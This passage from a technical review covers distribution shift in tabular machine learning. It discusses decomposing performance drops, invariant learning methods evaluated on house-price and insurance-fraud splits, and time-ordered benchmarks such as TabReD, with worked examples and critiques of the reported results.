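Adding the year built as an input doesn't solve the problem in the second row. A model could learn the average size for each year up to 1950, but it would have to extrapolate the averages for later years.

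This matters for *ZIN* in particular, because its method works only if the year has no direct effect on the target. Normalising removes an average premium for heritage, but if house sizes also change from year to year, it also makes the target depend on the year in a new way.

### Breaking a drop in performance into parts

Researchers can measure how much of a drop in performance comes from each kind of shift if they have labelled records from both sides of the cut. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a method for this, Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*.

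Since P(Y|X) is comparable only where both sides have records, they define a third, artificial mix of inputs, the shared distribution S. If p(x) is the density of an input on the training side and q(x) its density on the test side, the density of x under S is proportional to

p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both sides have many records, and zero where either side has none. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on training-side records with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its average loss on test-side records with the same inputs. The drop in performance is then the sum of three terms:

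- **The familiar-record term** is the average of R_P under S minus its average under the training mix. It is large if the inputs common to both sides are ones that the model already found hard before the cut.
- **The relation term** is the average of R_Q − R_P under S. The inputs are the same in both halves of the comparison, so any difference comes from P(Y|X).
- **The unfamiliar-record term** is the average of R_Q under the test mix minus its average under S. It is large if the model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the training data.

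The terms for familiar and unfamiliar records are both part of covariate shift, and Cai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the loss is split between them.

Nobody can draw records from S directly, so the method reweights the real ones. It has five steps:

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out training-side records and on test-side records.
2. Train a second model, a classifier, to predict from the inputs alone which side of the cut a record comes from. Call its estimated probability of the test side π(x).
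3. Weight each record by how much it looks as if it came from the other side. With equal numbers of records on the two sides, a training-side record gets a weight proportional to π(x) and a test-side record gets one proportional to 1 − π(x). Cai and colleagues give a correction for unequal numbers.
4. Compute the weighted average loss on each side. These are the estimates of R_P and R_Q averaged over S.
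5. Subtract consecutive averages to get the three terms.

Here is an example with two kinds of house, small and large, and 1,000 held-out houses from each side of the cut. On the training side, 800 are small and 200 are large, and the model's average error is $40,000 on small houses and $80,000 on large ones. On the test side, 400 are small and 600 are large, with average errors of $50,000 and $100,000. The overall average error rises from $48,000 to $80,000, so the drop in performance is $32,000.

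Of the 1,200 small houses in the pooled data, 400 come from the test side, so the classifier gives a small house a 1/3 probability of coming from that side. For a large house the probability is 600/800, or 3/4. Each house on the training side is weighted by this probability, which gives weighted counts of 267 small and 150 large, a mix of 64% to 36%. On the test side, the weights are 2/3 for small houses and 1/4 for large ones, which give the same mix.

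| Mix of small and large houses | Errors from | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Training side, 80% and 20% | training side | $48,000 |
| Shared, 64% and 36% | training side | $54,400 |
| Shared, 64% and 36% | test side | $68,000 |
| Test side, 40% and 60% | test side | $80,000 |

The familiar-record term is $6,400 and the unfamiliar-record term is $12,000, so covariate shift accounts for $18,400 of the drop. Conditional shift accounts for $13,600, the relation term.

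These amounts depend partly on the choice of S. The increase in error at fixed inputs would be $12,000 measured on the training mix and $16,000 on the test mix. Cai and colleagues also consider a shared distribution proportional to the smaller of the two densities, which would give about $13,300 here. They report that their broad conclusions did not depend much on the choice.

### What the method found in census data

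Cai and colleagues tried the method on American census records from 2018, using random forests to predict whether a person has a job. They built three shifts whose causes they knew, which makes the results a check on the method:

| Training records | Test records | Familiar-record term | Relation term | Unfamiliar-record term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 |
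| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under | All ages | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 |

The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, with standard errors of roughly one point or less.

In the West Virginia experiment, the researchers had removed the education column. People in Maryland tend to have more education, which affects employment, so people with the same recorded inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. The method correctly attributed most of the loss to the relation term. When the researchers restored the column and retrained on West Virginia, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

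In the housing split, the choice of columns may also determine what kind of shift a researcher finds. Yu and colleagues dropped the zip code. If old houses cluster in expensive districts and the remaining columns don't fully capture the district, dropping the zip code turns a difference in the mix of locations into a difference in P(Y|X).

In the third experiment, the training data included some people of every age. Cai and colleagues reweighted them to resemble the general population, and accuracy rose from 69% to 80%. When the training data had nobody over 25, there were no older people to give more weight to, so they trained a new model on people of all ages instead. Accuracy rose from 66% to 73%.

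The method also works on inputs that a network has constructed. Cai and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method called DANN on satellite images from before 2013 and from 2016 onwards. DANN builds features that look alike on both sides of a shift. With ordinary training, the relation term was about zero and the other two terms totalled 7.4 points. With DANN, those two terms fell to 1.7 points but the relation term rose to 5.3, so the loss had moved from one kind of shift to the other and its total was nearly the same. A researcher who reports that a method has removed the covariate shift across a cut should therefore report the relation term as well.

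### What the method cannot attribute

The 17.21 points for the model trained on people of 25 or under may not be purely covariate shift, even though the relation term is only −0.01. That term compares only young people, because only they occur on both sides of the cut. For a person of 50, there is no training-side loss to compare with. The model may fail on such people because it has never seen any, or because education and marital status relate to employment differently at 50 than at 22. The method puts both effects in the unfamiliar-record term.

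A split by year built is more extreme, because the two sides have no years in common. If the year is among the inputs, the classifier can separate the houses perfectly using that column alone. Then π(x) is 0 for every training house and 1 for every test house, all the weights are zero, and the weighted average is zero divided by zero. Cai and colleagues say that their decomposition is not valid without shared support. An imperfect classifier might still produce a number, but that number would depend on the few houses the classifier got wrong.

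Leaving the year out of the classifier's inputs avoids this problem, and Cai and colleagues allow any set of columns in place of X. The effects of the year then go into the relation term, which the method can't divide among materials, wear, heritage and survival. On the fraud task, the same step would compare younger and older customers with similar policies and claims, but it wouldn't separate the effects of age from those of generation.

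Even with good overlap, the relation term measures a change in the model's error, not a change in prices. Suppose a model values a certain kind of house at $300,000, but old houses of this kind sell for $280,000 and new ones for $320,000. The error is $20,000 on both sides of the cut, so the relation term is zero, although the price is $40,000 higher for the new houses.

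## Methods that use the year or age in training, and what they score

Breaking a loss into parts requires labelled records from both sides of the split, and an insurer that has never sold to people over 50 has none for that age group. Invariant learning uses only the training records. It uses each record's year or age to help identify inputs whose relation to the target is unstable, then discourages the model from relying on them.

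### Penalties for unstable inputs

These methods usually split the model into a feature extractor Φ, which turns the inputs into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. In the simplest case, Φ only selects columns. The methods aim to make the target independent of the split index given the features. For example, once Φ(X) is known for a house, its year of construction should give no further information about its price.

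Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) pursues this aim by requiring a single classifier to be the best possible one in every environment at once. Checking that requirement means solving a separate minimisation problem for each environment, which is hard to do during training. The practical version, IRMv1, therefore replaces the requirement with a penalty. If Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, IRMv1 minimises

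Σₑ [Rₑ + λ (dRₑ/dw at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the whole prediction, w is a number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the derivative is zero, scaling all predictions slightly up or down would not improve the fit in that environment. If it is negative, scaling them up slightly would. Lai and Wang (2024), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model*, point out that a zero derivative is necessary for a minimum but does not guarantee one.

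Risk extrapolation (REx) looks at the losses themselves and penalises their variance across environments:

Σₑ Rₑ + λ Var(Rₑ)

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) has no notion of a stable input. It minimises the loss in whichever environment is currently worst, maxₑ Rₑ.

Suppose a model predicts price from only one column, either plot size or living space, and the training data cover two decades. After rescaling, both columns and the price have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each decade. The correlation between living space and price is 0.6 in both decades, while the correlation between plot size and price is 0.9 in the first decade and 0.5 in the second. Ordinary training fits a slope of 0.6 to living space and 0.7 to plot size. A slope b on a column with correlation r has a mean squared error of 1 − 2br + b².

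| | Plot size | Living space |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the first decade | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Error in the second decade | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| ERM: total error | 1.02 | 1.28 |
| IRMv1 with λ = 10 | 2.59 | 1.28 |
| REx with λ = 10 | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| GroupDRO: worst error | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Lower figures are better, so ERM selects plot size and the other three methods select living space. If each method tunes its own slope, the figures change but each method still selects the same variable.

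Whether that choice improves predictions depends on the correlation for plot size among newer houses. If it drops to 0.1, the plot-size model has an error of 1.35 on those houses, against 0.64 for living space. If it goes back up to 0.9, the plot-size model has an error of 0.23, so the penalty has made the predictions worse.

REx can also penalize a stable column. It compares losses, so if prices in one decade are harder to predict than in another, living space will look unstable even though its relation to price never changes. GroupDRO protects only against decades that are in the training data. Liu and colleagues also mention the complaint that worst-case methods become too pessimistic when they guard against a large set of distributions.

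### Finding the environments from the year

All three objectives need environments, and a researcher who uses decades as the environments is guessing where the relations change. Two of the methods tested on house prices search for the environments automatically.

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), from Liu and colleagues, does this without the year. It starts by treating every column as unstable and groups records by how those columns relate to the target. For example, houses whose prices rise steeply with plot size go in one group and the rest in another. HRM then trains an invariant model on these groups, and the model drops some columns. HRM treats the dropped columns as the new unstable set and groups the records again.

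In *ZIN*, Lin and colleagues prove that no such method can work in general from inputs and targets alone. Their example has two yes-or-no columns and a yes-or-no target. Both columns match the target in 63.75% of the records, only the first matches in 11.25%, only the second in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. One explanation is that the first column matches the target 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Another is that the second column matches 85% of the time in both environments, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Both explanations produce the same pooled table, so the table can't show which column is stable.

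They confirmed this with images of coloured handwritten digits. EIIL, a method that infers environments without extra information, scored 67.2% when the digit's shape was the stable feature and 17.8% when the colour was. IRM, which received the true environments, scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases.

The ZIN method uses the year as the missing information. Its training has four parts:

1. A small network reads only the year and gives each house a share in each of K environments, for example 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. K is 2 by default.
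2. For each environment, the method fits a separate classifier to the houses, weighted by these shares.
3. The penalty is the amount by which the separate classifiers reduce the loss, compared with the shared classifier.
4. The small network trains to make this penalty as large as possible, while the model trains to keep the penalty and its own loss small.

In the plot-size model above, if the network separates the two decades, the separate classifiers can use slopes of 0.9 and 0.5. Their errors fall from 0.23 and 0.79 to 0.19 and 0.75, so the penalty is 0.04. If the network separated odd years from even years, the slope would be 0.7 in both halves and the penalty would be zero. Training the network to maximise the penalty therefore makes it separate the decades. For living space, the penalty is zero under either division.

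Normalising the price can violate ZIN's condition on the year. ZIN also requires every unstable column to be unstable under some division of the training years. A column whose relation to price changes only after 1950 does not meet this requirement. Lin and colleagues prove that the solution will then include the column, because it lowers the loss without incurring a penalty.

Lai and Wang kept ZIN's way of inferring environments and changed the penalty. They show that IRM's squared derivative is a form of total variation. Image software often measures total variation with absolute changes instead of squared ones, to remove noise while keeping sharp edges. Lai and Wang's method likewise averages the absolute derivatives and then squares the average. Derivatives of 0.28 and −0.28 in two environments give a penalty of 0.078 under both the squared and absolute versions. Derivatives of 0 and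 0.56 give 0.157 under the squared version and 0.078 under the absolute one, so the absolute version puts a smaller penalty on an instability confined to one environment.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization* (Wang, Lai and Zhong, 2025) also makes the penalty strength λ trainable. For house prices, a second network takes the prediction model's 545 weights and outputs λ. Training adjusts this network to increase the penalty and the prediction model to reduce the total loss.

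A split by year built is unlikely to meet a condition of the theory behind both papers. Lai and Wang show that every environment the model will face must be either one of the training environments or a combination of them. In their example, a model trained on scenes of grass and desert may learn to handle a mixture of the two, but probably not scenes of outer space. For houses, the decades after 1950 would have to be combinations of earlier decades, which can't be checked with records that stop in 1950.

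### Why narrow bins fail

Year and age are continuous, so a researcher has to choose how wide to make the bins that serve as environments. Wide bins can hide changes within them. Narrow bins contain few records, so the estimated penalty is mostly noise.

To apply REx to the two columns from the example, suppose that each environment is a single year, plot size has a correlation of 0.9 in half of the years and 0.5 in the others, and all the variables are normally distributed. The true variance of the loss across years is then zero for living space and 0.078 for plot size. But a year's average loss over a few houses varies by chance, which adds to the variance that REx measures. The first two rows below use the average numbers of houses per construction year in King County and Ames.

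| Houses per environment | REx variance, living space | REx variance, plot size |
|---|---|---|
| 186 | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

When each environment contains only one house, REx penalises living space, the stable column, more heavily. Predictions from living space have errors that vary more from house to house, and at this bin size the penalty measures little besides that variation.

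In *Continuous Invariance Learning*, Lin and colleagues consider one stable column, one unstable column and n records spread equally over the environments. They prove that REx fails to identify the stable column with probability at least 1/4 once the number of environments reaches a constant multiple of √n. They draw the two columns' noise levels independently from the same distribution, so the stable column is the noisier one half of the time. With enough environments, a moderate excess of noise in the stable column, which occurs with probability 1/4, reverses REx's ranking of the two columns.

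The √n threshold is doubtful. The same proposition states that REx almost surely succeeds if the number of records per environment grows without limit, as it does with √n environments of √n records each. The proof sketch also suggests a higher threshold. With T environments, the noise adds a term proportional to T²/n, while the genuine penalty grows in proportion to T. The two become comparable only when T is of the order of n, so that each environment holds a small, fixed number of records. Under either threshold, REx fails with one record per environment, which is what a truly continuous index produces.

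The experiment that accompanies the proof uses 50,000 images of coloured digits in two classes. The colour matches the class for 90% of images in one environment and 80% in the other. Lin and colleagues randomly split these two environments into 4, 8, 16 and eventually 1,024 smaller ones. The images stayed the same, but the accuracy of IRMv1 and REx on the test images fell as the number of environments rose. With 1,024 environments of about 50 images each, IRMv1 scored 50.4% and REx 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Seven other invariant learning methods scored between 47.2% and 58.3%, and the method Lin and colleagues propose scored 67.2%.

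They also generated 2,000 artificial records with an index from 0 to 100, where bins that were too wide again lowered the score. IRMv1 scored 53.1% with two bins, 55.4% with four, 47.9% with eight and 30.7% with sixteen. With a hundred bins it scored 25.9%, about the same as ERM's 25.3%.

### Predicting the year from the features

Lin and colleagues' method, CIL, avoids bins by checking whether the distribution of the year, given the features, is the same for every value of the target. Existing methods check whether the distribution of the target, given the features, is the same in every year. CIL has more data in each group it compares, because a single year may have only ten houses, while the groups above and below the average price each have hundreds.

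CIL trains two extra networks. One, h, predicts the year from the features alone, and the other, g, predicts it from the features and the target. If the features are stable, the target gives no further hint about the year, and the two predict equally well. The objective is the average of

ℓ(w(Φ(x)), y) + λ [(h(Φ(x)) − t)² − (g(Φ(x), y) − t)²]

where t is the year. The network g trains to make this large, by predicting the year as well as it can, while Φ, w and h train to make it small.

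For example, suppose 100 houses have large plots, 50 from 1905 and 50 from 1945. In 1905, 40 of the 50 sold for more than the average, and in 1945 only 10 did. Without the target, the best guess of the year is 1925 for every house, with a mean squared error of 400. With the target, the best guess is 1913 for a house above the average and 1937 for one below it, and the error falls to 256. The penalty on plot size is the difference, 144. If 30 of 50 houses with a large living space sold above the average in each year, the target wouldn't help to date them, and the penalty on living space would be zero.

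This explains why the house-price task in that paper has a yes-or-no target, or at least why such a target is convenient. If the target were the exact price, few records would share each value, and the groups would again be too small.

The test compares only average years, so it can miss a relation that changes over time. Suppose large plots go with high prices in 1905 and 1945 and with low prices in 1925. The average year is 1925 for both groups, so the penalty is zero although the relation has reversed twice. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that training networks against each other can end in a poor solution.

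Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Domain Generalization*, use the index to predict how the model should change, whereas the methods above use it to decide what to ignore. They assume that P(Y|X) varies smoothly with the index and learn to convert the model parameters for one index value into those for another. If a square foot adds $250 to the price of a house from 1910, $240 for one from 1920 and $230 for one from 1930, an invariant learner has no stable rate to keep. This approach would continue the series to $200 for 1960, whether or not the trend holds. They tested it on satellite images, scientific documents and traffic, so they report no score for the housing or insurance tables.

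### Accuracy on house prices and insurance fraud

*Continuous Invariance Learning* reports accuracy on both tasks, averaged over five runs. In the table below, IIBNet is an invariant learning method that also limits how much information the features retain, and Diversify was designed for time series. "Bins" means the method received decades for houses and age bands for customers, and "continuous" means it received the original year or age.

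| Method | Houses, 1900–1950 | Houses, after 1950 | Fraud, aged 19–49 | Fraud, aged 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.36 | 73.94 | 79.98 | 72.84 |
| IRMv1, bins | 84.29 | 73.46 | 75.22 | 67.28 |
| IRMv1, continuous | 82.45 | 75.40 | 54.98 | 52.09 |
| REx, bins | 84.23 | 71.30 | 78.71 | 73.20 |
| REx, continuous | 83.59 | 68.82 | 78.12 | 72.90 |
| GroupDRO | 85.25 | 74.76 | 86.32 | 71.14 |
| IIBNet | 52.99 | 47.48 | 73.73 | 69.17 |
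| Diversify | 81.14 | 70.77 | 72.90 | 63.14 |
| CIL | 82.51 | 79.29 | 80.30 | 75.01 |

Lin and colleagues label the columns for the training range "ID", but these are probably scores on the records that the models trained on. The paper's text calls them training accuracy, and an appendix repeats the "ID" digit scores under the label "Train". The drop from the first column to the second would then include ordinary overfitting as well as the effect of the split.

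On houses built after 1950, CIL beats ERM by 5.35 points. The best baseline in the paper's table is IRMv1 with the continuous index, at 75.40%, which CIL beats by 3.89 points. The paper's text instead names GroupDRO as the best baseline and states that CIL beats the best baseline by "over 5%". CIL's lead over IRMv1 is 5.2% as a ratio, but elsewhere the paper uses percentages for differences in points. CIL leads GroupDRO by 4.53 points, so its lead is over 5 points only against ERM and the weaker methods.

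On insurance fraud, CIL scores 75.01%, which is 1.81 points above REx, the best baseline in the main table. The lead depends on the number of age bands. The text describes five-year bands, which would make six, but the REx score of 73.20% matches the appendix result for ten bands. With two bands, REx scored 74.43%, which reduces CIL's lead to 0.58 points. The appendix row for CIL repeats scores from the artificial data, so the main table has the only usable CIL figure.

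The same appendix reports mixed results for narrow bins on real tables. On fraud, IRMv1's score fell from 71.52% with two bins to 52.09% with fifty, much as the theory predicts. On house prices, it rose from 72.68% to 75.40%. REx's score dropped about two points on both tasks.

Most of the fraud scores may be no better than always answering "no fraud". If the data are the small file of claims, that constant answer scores 75.0%, and CIL's 75.01% is the only score for customers aged 50 to 64 that reaches it. If they are the larger file, the constant answer scores 94.0%, at least 19 points above every method. Most of the methods would be well ahead of it only if the researchers had balanced the classes.

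An exact comparison with always answering "no fraud" requires the fraud share among the older customers alone. CIL beats that answer only if the share is above 24.99%, and ERM only if it is above 27.16%. Each threshold is 100% minus the method's accuracy.

The house-price scores are easier to defend, because always answering "below average" is probably right for far fewer than 74% of the houses. If prices within a year are log-normal, a common approximation, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 40% of houses sell above the average and always answering "below average" scores 60%. ERM scores well above 60%, but IIBNet scores only 47.48%.

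### Squared error on house prices

Three papers report mean squared errors for the normalised price of houses built after 1950. With the usual normalisation formula, always predicting the year's average gives an error of 1, so an error of 0.4 means the model accounts for about 60% of the variation in price among houses of the same year.

| Method | Lin and colleagues, *ZIN* (2022) | Lai and Wang (2024) | Wang and colleagues (2025) |
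|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.476 | 0.441 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.689 | 0.736 | – |
| IRM | 0.446 | 0.817 | 0.459 |
| EIIL | 0.963 | 0.394 | 0.364 |
| HRM | 0.462 | 0.595 | – |
| TIVA | – | 0.442 | 0.387 |
| ZIN | 0.334 | 0.429 | 0.320 |
| Minimax-TV, the 2024 method | – | 0.340 | 0.334 |
| OOD-TV-Minimax, the 2025 method | – | – | 0.262 |

TIVA, a later method related to ZIN, automatically chooses which inputs to infer environments from. The 2024 and 2025 papers also include variants that are given the decades as environments, and these did worse than the variants that infer environments from the year. The errors reported for the same method vary considerably between papers, most of all for EIIL.

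Ordinary training does reasonably well on this task. In the first two papers, its error is below 0.5, far lower than GroupDRO's. GroupDRO's error in its worst test period is above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average.

ERM fits the training houses much more closely than the newer ones. In *ZIN*, its error was 0.114 on the training houses and 0.476 on the test houses, while ZIN's errors were 0.228 and 0.334. Part of ZIN's advantage on the test houses may come from fitting the training data less closely, which a researcher can also achieve with simpler methods, such as stopping training earlier or penalising large weights. None of the three tables includes ordinary training with stronger regularisation, so they don't show how much of the advantage comes from using the year rather than from the looser fit.

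Lin and colleagues tested whether the year helps methods that don't normally use it by giving it to HRM and EIIL as an additional input. They concluded that both did worse. EIIL's error did rise, from 0.963 to 0.970, but HRM's average error fell from 0.462 to 0.422, and only its error in the worst test period rose, from 0.572 to 0.587.

In all four papers with scores on these tasks, the paper's own method scores best, and many of the comparisons are between methods by the same people. Peng Cui is an author of both HRM and ZIN, and TIVA shares several authors with ZIN. Zhao-Rong Lai is an author of both total-variation papers, so Wang and colleagues' comparison with the 2024 method is between two versions of one line of work. They also left out ERM, the baseline that would show how much either version improves on ordinary training. Yong Lin is the first author of both *ZIN* and *Continuous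 Invariance Learning*. The later paper doesn't compare its method with ZIN, although both papers use the same housing split and ZIN was designed to take the year as an input.

None of the four papers tests a GBDT or any other strong method for tabular data. In the two total-variation papers, nearly all the methods predict house prices with the same network, which has 15 inputs and one layer of 32 units. HRM and TIVA use a linear model, which may explain some of the gap between them and the best methods. XGBoost was already a standard choice for tabular data when the earliest of these papers appeared. The normalised target suits it better than raw prices would, because it doesn't have to predict a price level outside the training range. The lowest error in the table, 0.262, is the best result among small neural networks, and a well-tuned GBDT might do better or worse.

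## Test records that come later in time: insurance quotes, home sales and loans

A second body of work compares prediction models for tables in general, and GBDTs play a much larger part in it. Researchers in this field have also begun to split records by the date when somebody asked for an insurance quote, bought a home or took out a loan, rather than by the year when a house was built. They test on the latest records.

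Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2025), in *TabReD*, collected eight tables for such tests. Four come from Kaggle competitions and four from prediction systems at the Russian technology company Yandex. Each table is split in time order into training, validation and test records.

| Table | What the model predicts | Records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesite Insurance | whether a customer buys the home insurance on offer | 260,000 | 299 |
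| Sberbank Housing | sale price of a home in Moscow | 28,000 | 392 |
| HomeCredit Default | whether a bank client defaults on a loan | 381,000 of 1.5 million | 696 |
| Ecom Offers | whether a shopper redeems a discount | 160,000 | 119 |
| Cooking Time | how long a restaurant takes over an order | 319,000 of 12.8 million | 192 |
| Delivery ETA | how long a grocery delivery takes | 350,000 of 17.0 million | 223 |
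| Maps Routing | travel time by car | 279,000 of 13.6 million | 986 |
| Weather | temperature | 423,000 of 16.9 million | 103 |

The Sberbank table is the closest counterpart to the house-price tasks of the invariant learning papers. It has 392 features, compared with 19 in the King County file, and they describe the home, its neighbourhood and the national economy at the time of the sale. *TabReD* (2025), Yandex Research's short description of the benchmark, gives a median of 261 features, compared with 13 to 23 in earlier benchmarks.

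### An audit of 100 earlier tables

Rubachev and colleagues also checked 100 tables from earlier benchmarks. Eleven had leakage, meaning the model gets information about the answer that it wouldn't have in real use. Another 13 were synthetic or had no traceable source, and 25 held data that isn't naturally tabular, such as images flattened into columns.

Among the tables without such problems, 53 held records from different dates, so their data could drift over time. Only 15 of these had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split, and eight of the 15 came from TableShift, the benchmark by Gardner and colleagues. None of the audited benchmarks used time-ordered splits.

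The audit includes two tables from the invariant learning papers. Benchmarks usually shuffle the rows of the King County file even though it has sale dates, and the Adult income table has no dates to split by.

### How neighbouring records give the answer away

A random split of dated records can cause time leakage. Suppose five identical flats in one building sell at one-week intervals, and a cut in mortgage rates on 10 March pushes up prices. The table has no column for mortgage rates.

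| Sold on | Price | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | $200,000 | train | train |
| 8 March | $202,000 | train | train |
| 15 March | $230,000 | train | test |
| 22 March | $233,000 | test | test |
| 29 March | $232,000 | train | test |

A simple model predicts a flat's price by averaging the prices of the two training flats with the closest sale dates. With the random split, it uses the sales of 15 and 29 March to predict $231,000 for the flat sold on 22 March, which is $2,000 too low. With the time-ordered split, it has to use the sales of 1 and 8 March and predicts $201,000, which is $32,000 too low. A firm that trained its model on 10 March would have made the larger error, because the later sales hadn't happened yet.

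With a random split, nearly every test record has such a neighbour in the training set. If 80% of the records go into training, only about 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of test records will have neither of their two neighbours there.

Deleting the date may not help, because any column that changes slowly over time can stand in for it. In the Sberbank table, homes sold at about the same time share the same economic indicators. With a random split, a model could use those indicators to infer roughly when a home was sold and base its prediction on the prices of training homes sold around then.

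In the preprint version of *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case from the Australian electricity market, where the task is to predict whether the price will go up or down. With a random split, models that look up similar training records reach almost 100% accuracy. The researchers found the same problem in a table of bike rentals, where a model can use the hours just before and after the one it has to predict.

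Not all of the eleven leaks involve time. In one table, the model has to predict how long a matrix multiplication takes, and its inputs include three other timings of the same multiplication.

### The same tables split by date and at random

Rubachev and colleagues then measured how much the choice of split matters on their own eight tables. According to the preprint, they made three time-ordered splits by sliding a window along the records in date order. For a table covering ten months, the first split might train on months 1 to 6, validate on month 7 and test on month 8, and the other two would start one and two months later. They also made three random splits with parts of the same sizes. They trained each model with 15 seeds on every split, so each model had 45 runs for each kind of split.

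The preprint compares XGBoost, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an MLP with embeddings, and TabR. An MLP is the plainest kind of neural network. The version with embeddings turns each number into a longer list of numbers before processing it. TabR, a retrieval-based model, finds the training records most similar to the test record and uses their targets in its prediction.

Scores were generally worse on the later records than on the random test sets. They also varied more between random seeds, most noticeably for home prices, delivery times and discount offers, so a small difference between models on later records is weaker evidence that one is better.

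The ranking of the models changed too. In the published version, Rubachev and colleagues report each model's average percentage improvement over the plain MLP across the eight tables. They also add a third condition that keeps the time-ordered split but gives the models only the 20 most important features.

| Model | Random splits | Time-ordered splits | Time-ordered, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
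| XGBoost | +2.02% | +0.91% | +0.97% |
| MLP with embeddings | +0.47% | +0.61% | +0.69% |
| Ensemble of plain MLPs | +0.28% | +0.67% | +0.52% |
| TabR | +0.60% | −2.78% | +1.09% |

XGBoost's lead over the plain MLP fell by more than half when the test records came later in time. In the preprint's comparison, its margin over the networks shrank on six of the eight tables, including Homesite Insurance and Sberbank Housing. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that GBDTs may be less robust to shift, or that they may exploit time leakage when the split is random. The second explanation is plausible because a tree can isolate a single week's records with two thresholds on a slowly changing column. The experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, since either would shrink the lead on later records.

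XGBoost was still one of the best models on the later records. The table below gives the scores for the three datasets closest to the housing and insurance tasks. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random defaulter than to a random client who repays. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Homesite Insurance, AUC | HomeCredit Default, AUC | Sberbank Housing, root mean squared error |
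|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.9290 | 0.8168 | 0.2509 |
| Plain MLP | 0.9500 | 0.8545 | 0.2508 |
| MLP with embeddings | 0.9621 | 0.8568 | 0.2438 |
| TabR | 0.9487 | 0.8501 | 0.2820 |
| XGBoost | 0.9601 | 0.8670 | 0.2419 |

On home prices, the linear model's error is nearly the same as the plain MLP's and lower than TabR's. The size of the errors suggests that the target is the logarithm of the price, in which case an error of 0.24 means predictions are typically off by roughly a quarter of the price. An ensemble of MLPs with embeddings had the best average rank across all eight tables, at 2.4, followed by XGBoost at 2.9.

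Two methods designed for shifting data, Deep CORAL and deep feature reweighting, ranked behind the plain MLP overall. Deep CORAL trains a network to build similar features for records from different periods, which here were nine consecutive chunks of the training records. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer of the network, here on the latest 20% of the training records. On home prices, Deep CORAL raised the error from 0.2508 to 0.2645, while deep feature reweighting lowered it slightly, to 0.2494.

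### Errors that fall with time

Prediction errors can rise or fall on records from later dates. Rubachev and colleagues tracked the errors of an ensemble of MLPs through the validation and test periods. On Homesite Insurance and Sberbank Housing, errors grew over time, as did a measure of how far the data had shifted. On Cooking Time, errors rose at particular times of day. On HomeCredit Default, the error rate fell over the months.

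Rubachev and colleagues point out that the shift can harm a model even when its error falls, because the task may have become easier. If the share of clients who default fell from 4% to 2%, a model that never predicts a default would halve its error rate, but a model trained on records from the later months might do better still. Liu and colleagues' relative regret would measure this loss, because it compares a model with the best one trained on data from the test side of the split.

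### Why similar old records can mislead

TabR's results changed the most between the two kinds of split. It beat the plain MLP on random splits, though mostly because of its gain on the Weather table, and fell well behind on later records. This may be because the old records it looks up have outdated targets. For example, a flat that sold before the market moved is a poor guide to the price of a flat today, even if the two match in every column.

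In the column for 20 features, where the split is still by date, TabR beat the plain MLP by 1.09%, so time cannot be the whole explanation. Rubachev and colleagues suspect that noisy and overlapping features make it harder to find records that are truly similar. This comparison makes all the models look slightly better, because the plain MLP does 5.65% worse with 20 features than with the full set.

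Several tabular foundation models also retrieve training records to use as context. In *TabDivER*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "retrieval drift" for when records with similar inputs come to have different targets over time. Their method selects records that resemble the test record but differ from each other. They tested it on six of the TabReD tables, leaving out HomeCredit Default and Maps Routing because these have too many features for the models.

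The average AUC rose from 0.904 to 0.909 for TabPFN-v2 and from 0.907 to 0.913 for TabDPT, but fell from 0.919 to 0.916 for TabICL and from 0.922 to 0.916 for LimiX. Gu and colleagues think TabPFN-v2 gains because its context is small, and TabDPT gains because its usual method of looking up the nearest records tends to pick outdated ones. They think TabICL and LimiX don't gain because they already get varied or relevant records.

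These scores are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Only two of the six tables, Homesite Insurance and Ecom Offers, have a yes-or-no target. Gu and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.909 for XGBoost, but the two scores Rubachev and colleagues report, 0.9601 and 0.5763, average 0.768. The two teams must have prepared or scored the data differently, and changes of 0.003 to 0.006 are small compared with that gap.

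### Flight delays

A table of flights gives a direct estimate of how much a random split can overstate a model's performance. In *Aeolus*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used 287,845 American flights from 1 to 15 June 2024 to train and test seven neural networks that predict whether a flight will arrive late. They split the flights once at random and once by time, with the earliest 60% for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 20% for testing.

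| Model | AUC, time-ordered | AUC, random | Accuracy, time-ordered | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.600 | 0.645 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| AutoInt | 0.623 | 0.671 | 0.708 | 0.724 |
| ResNet | 0.557 | 0.640 | 0.750 | 0.782 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.562 | 0.623 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Tangos | 0.616 | 0.639 | 0.679 | 0.783 |
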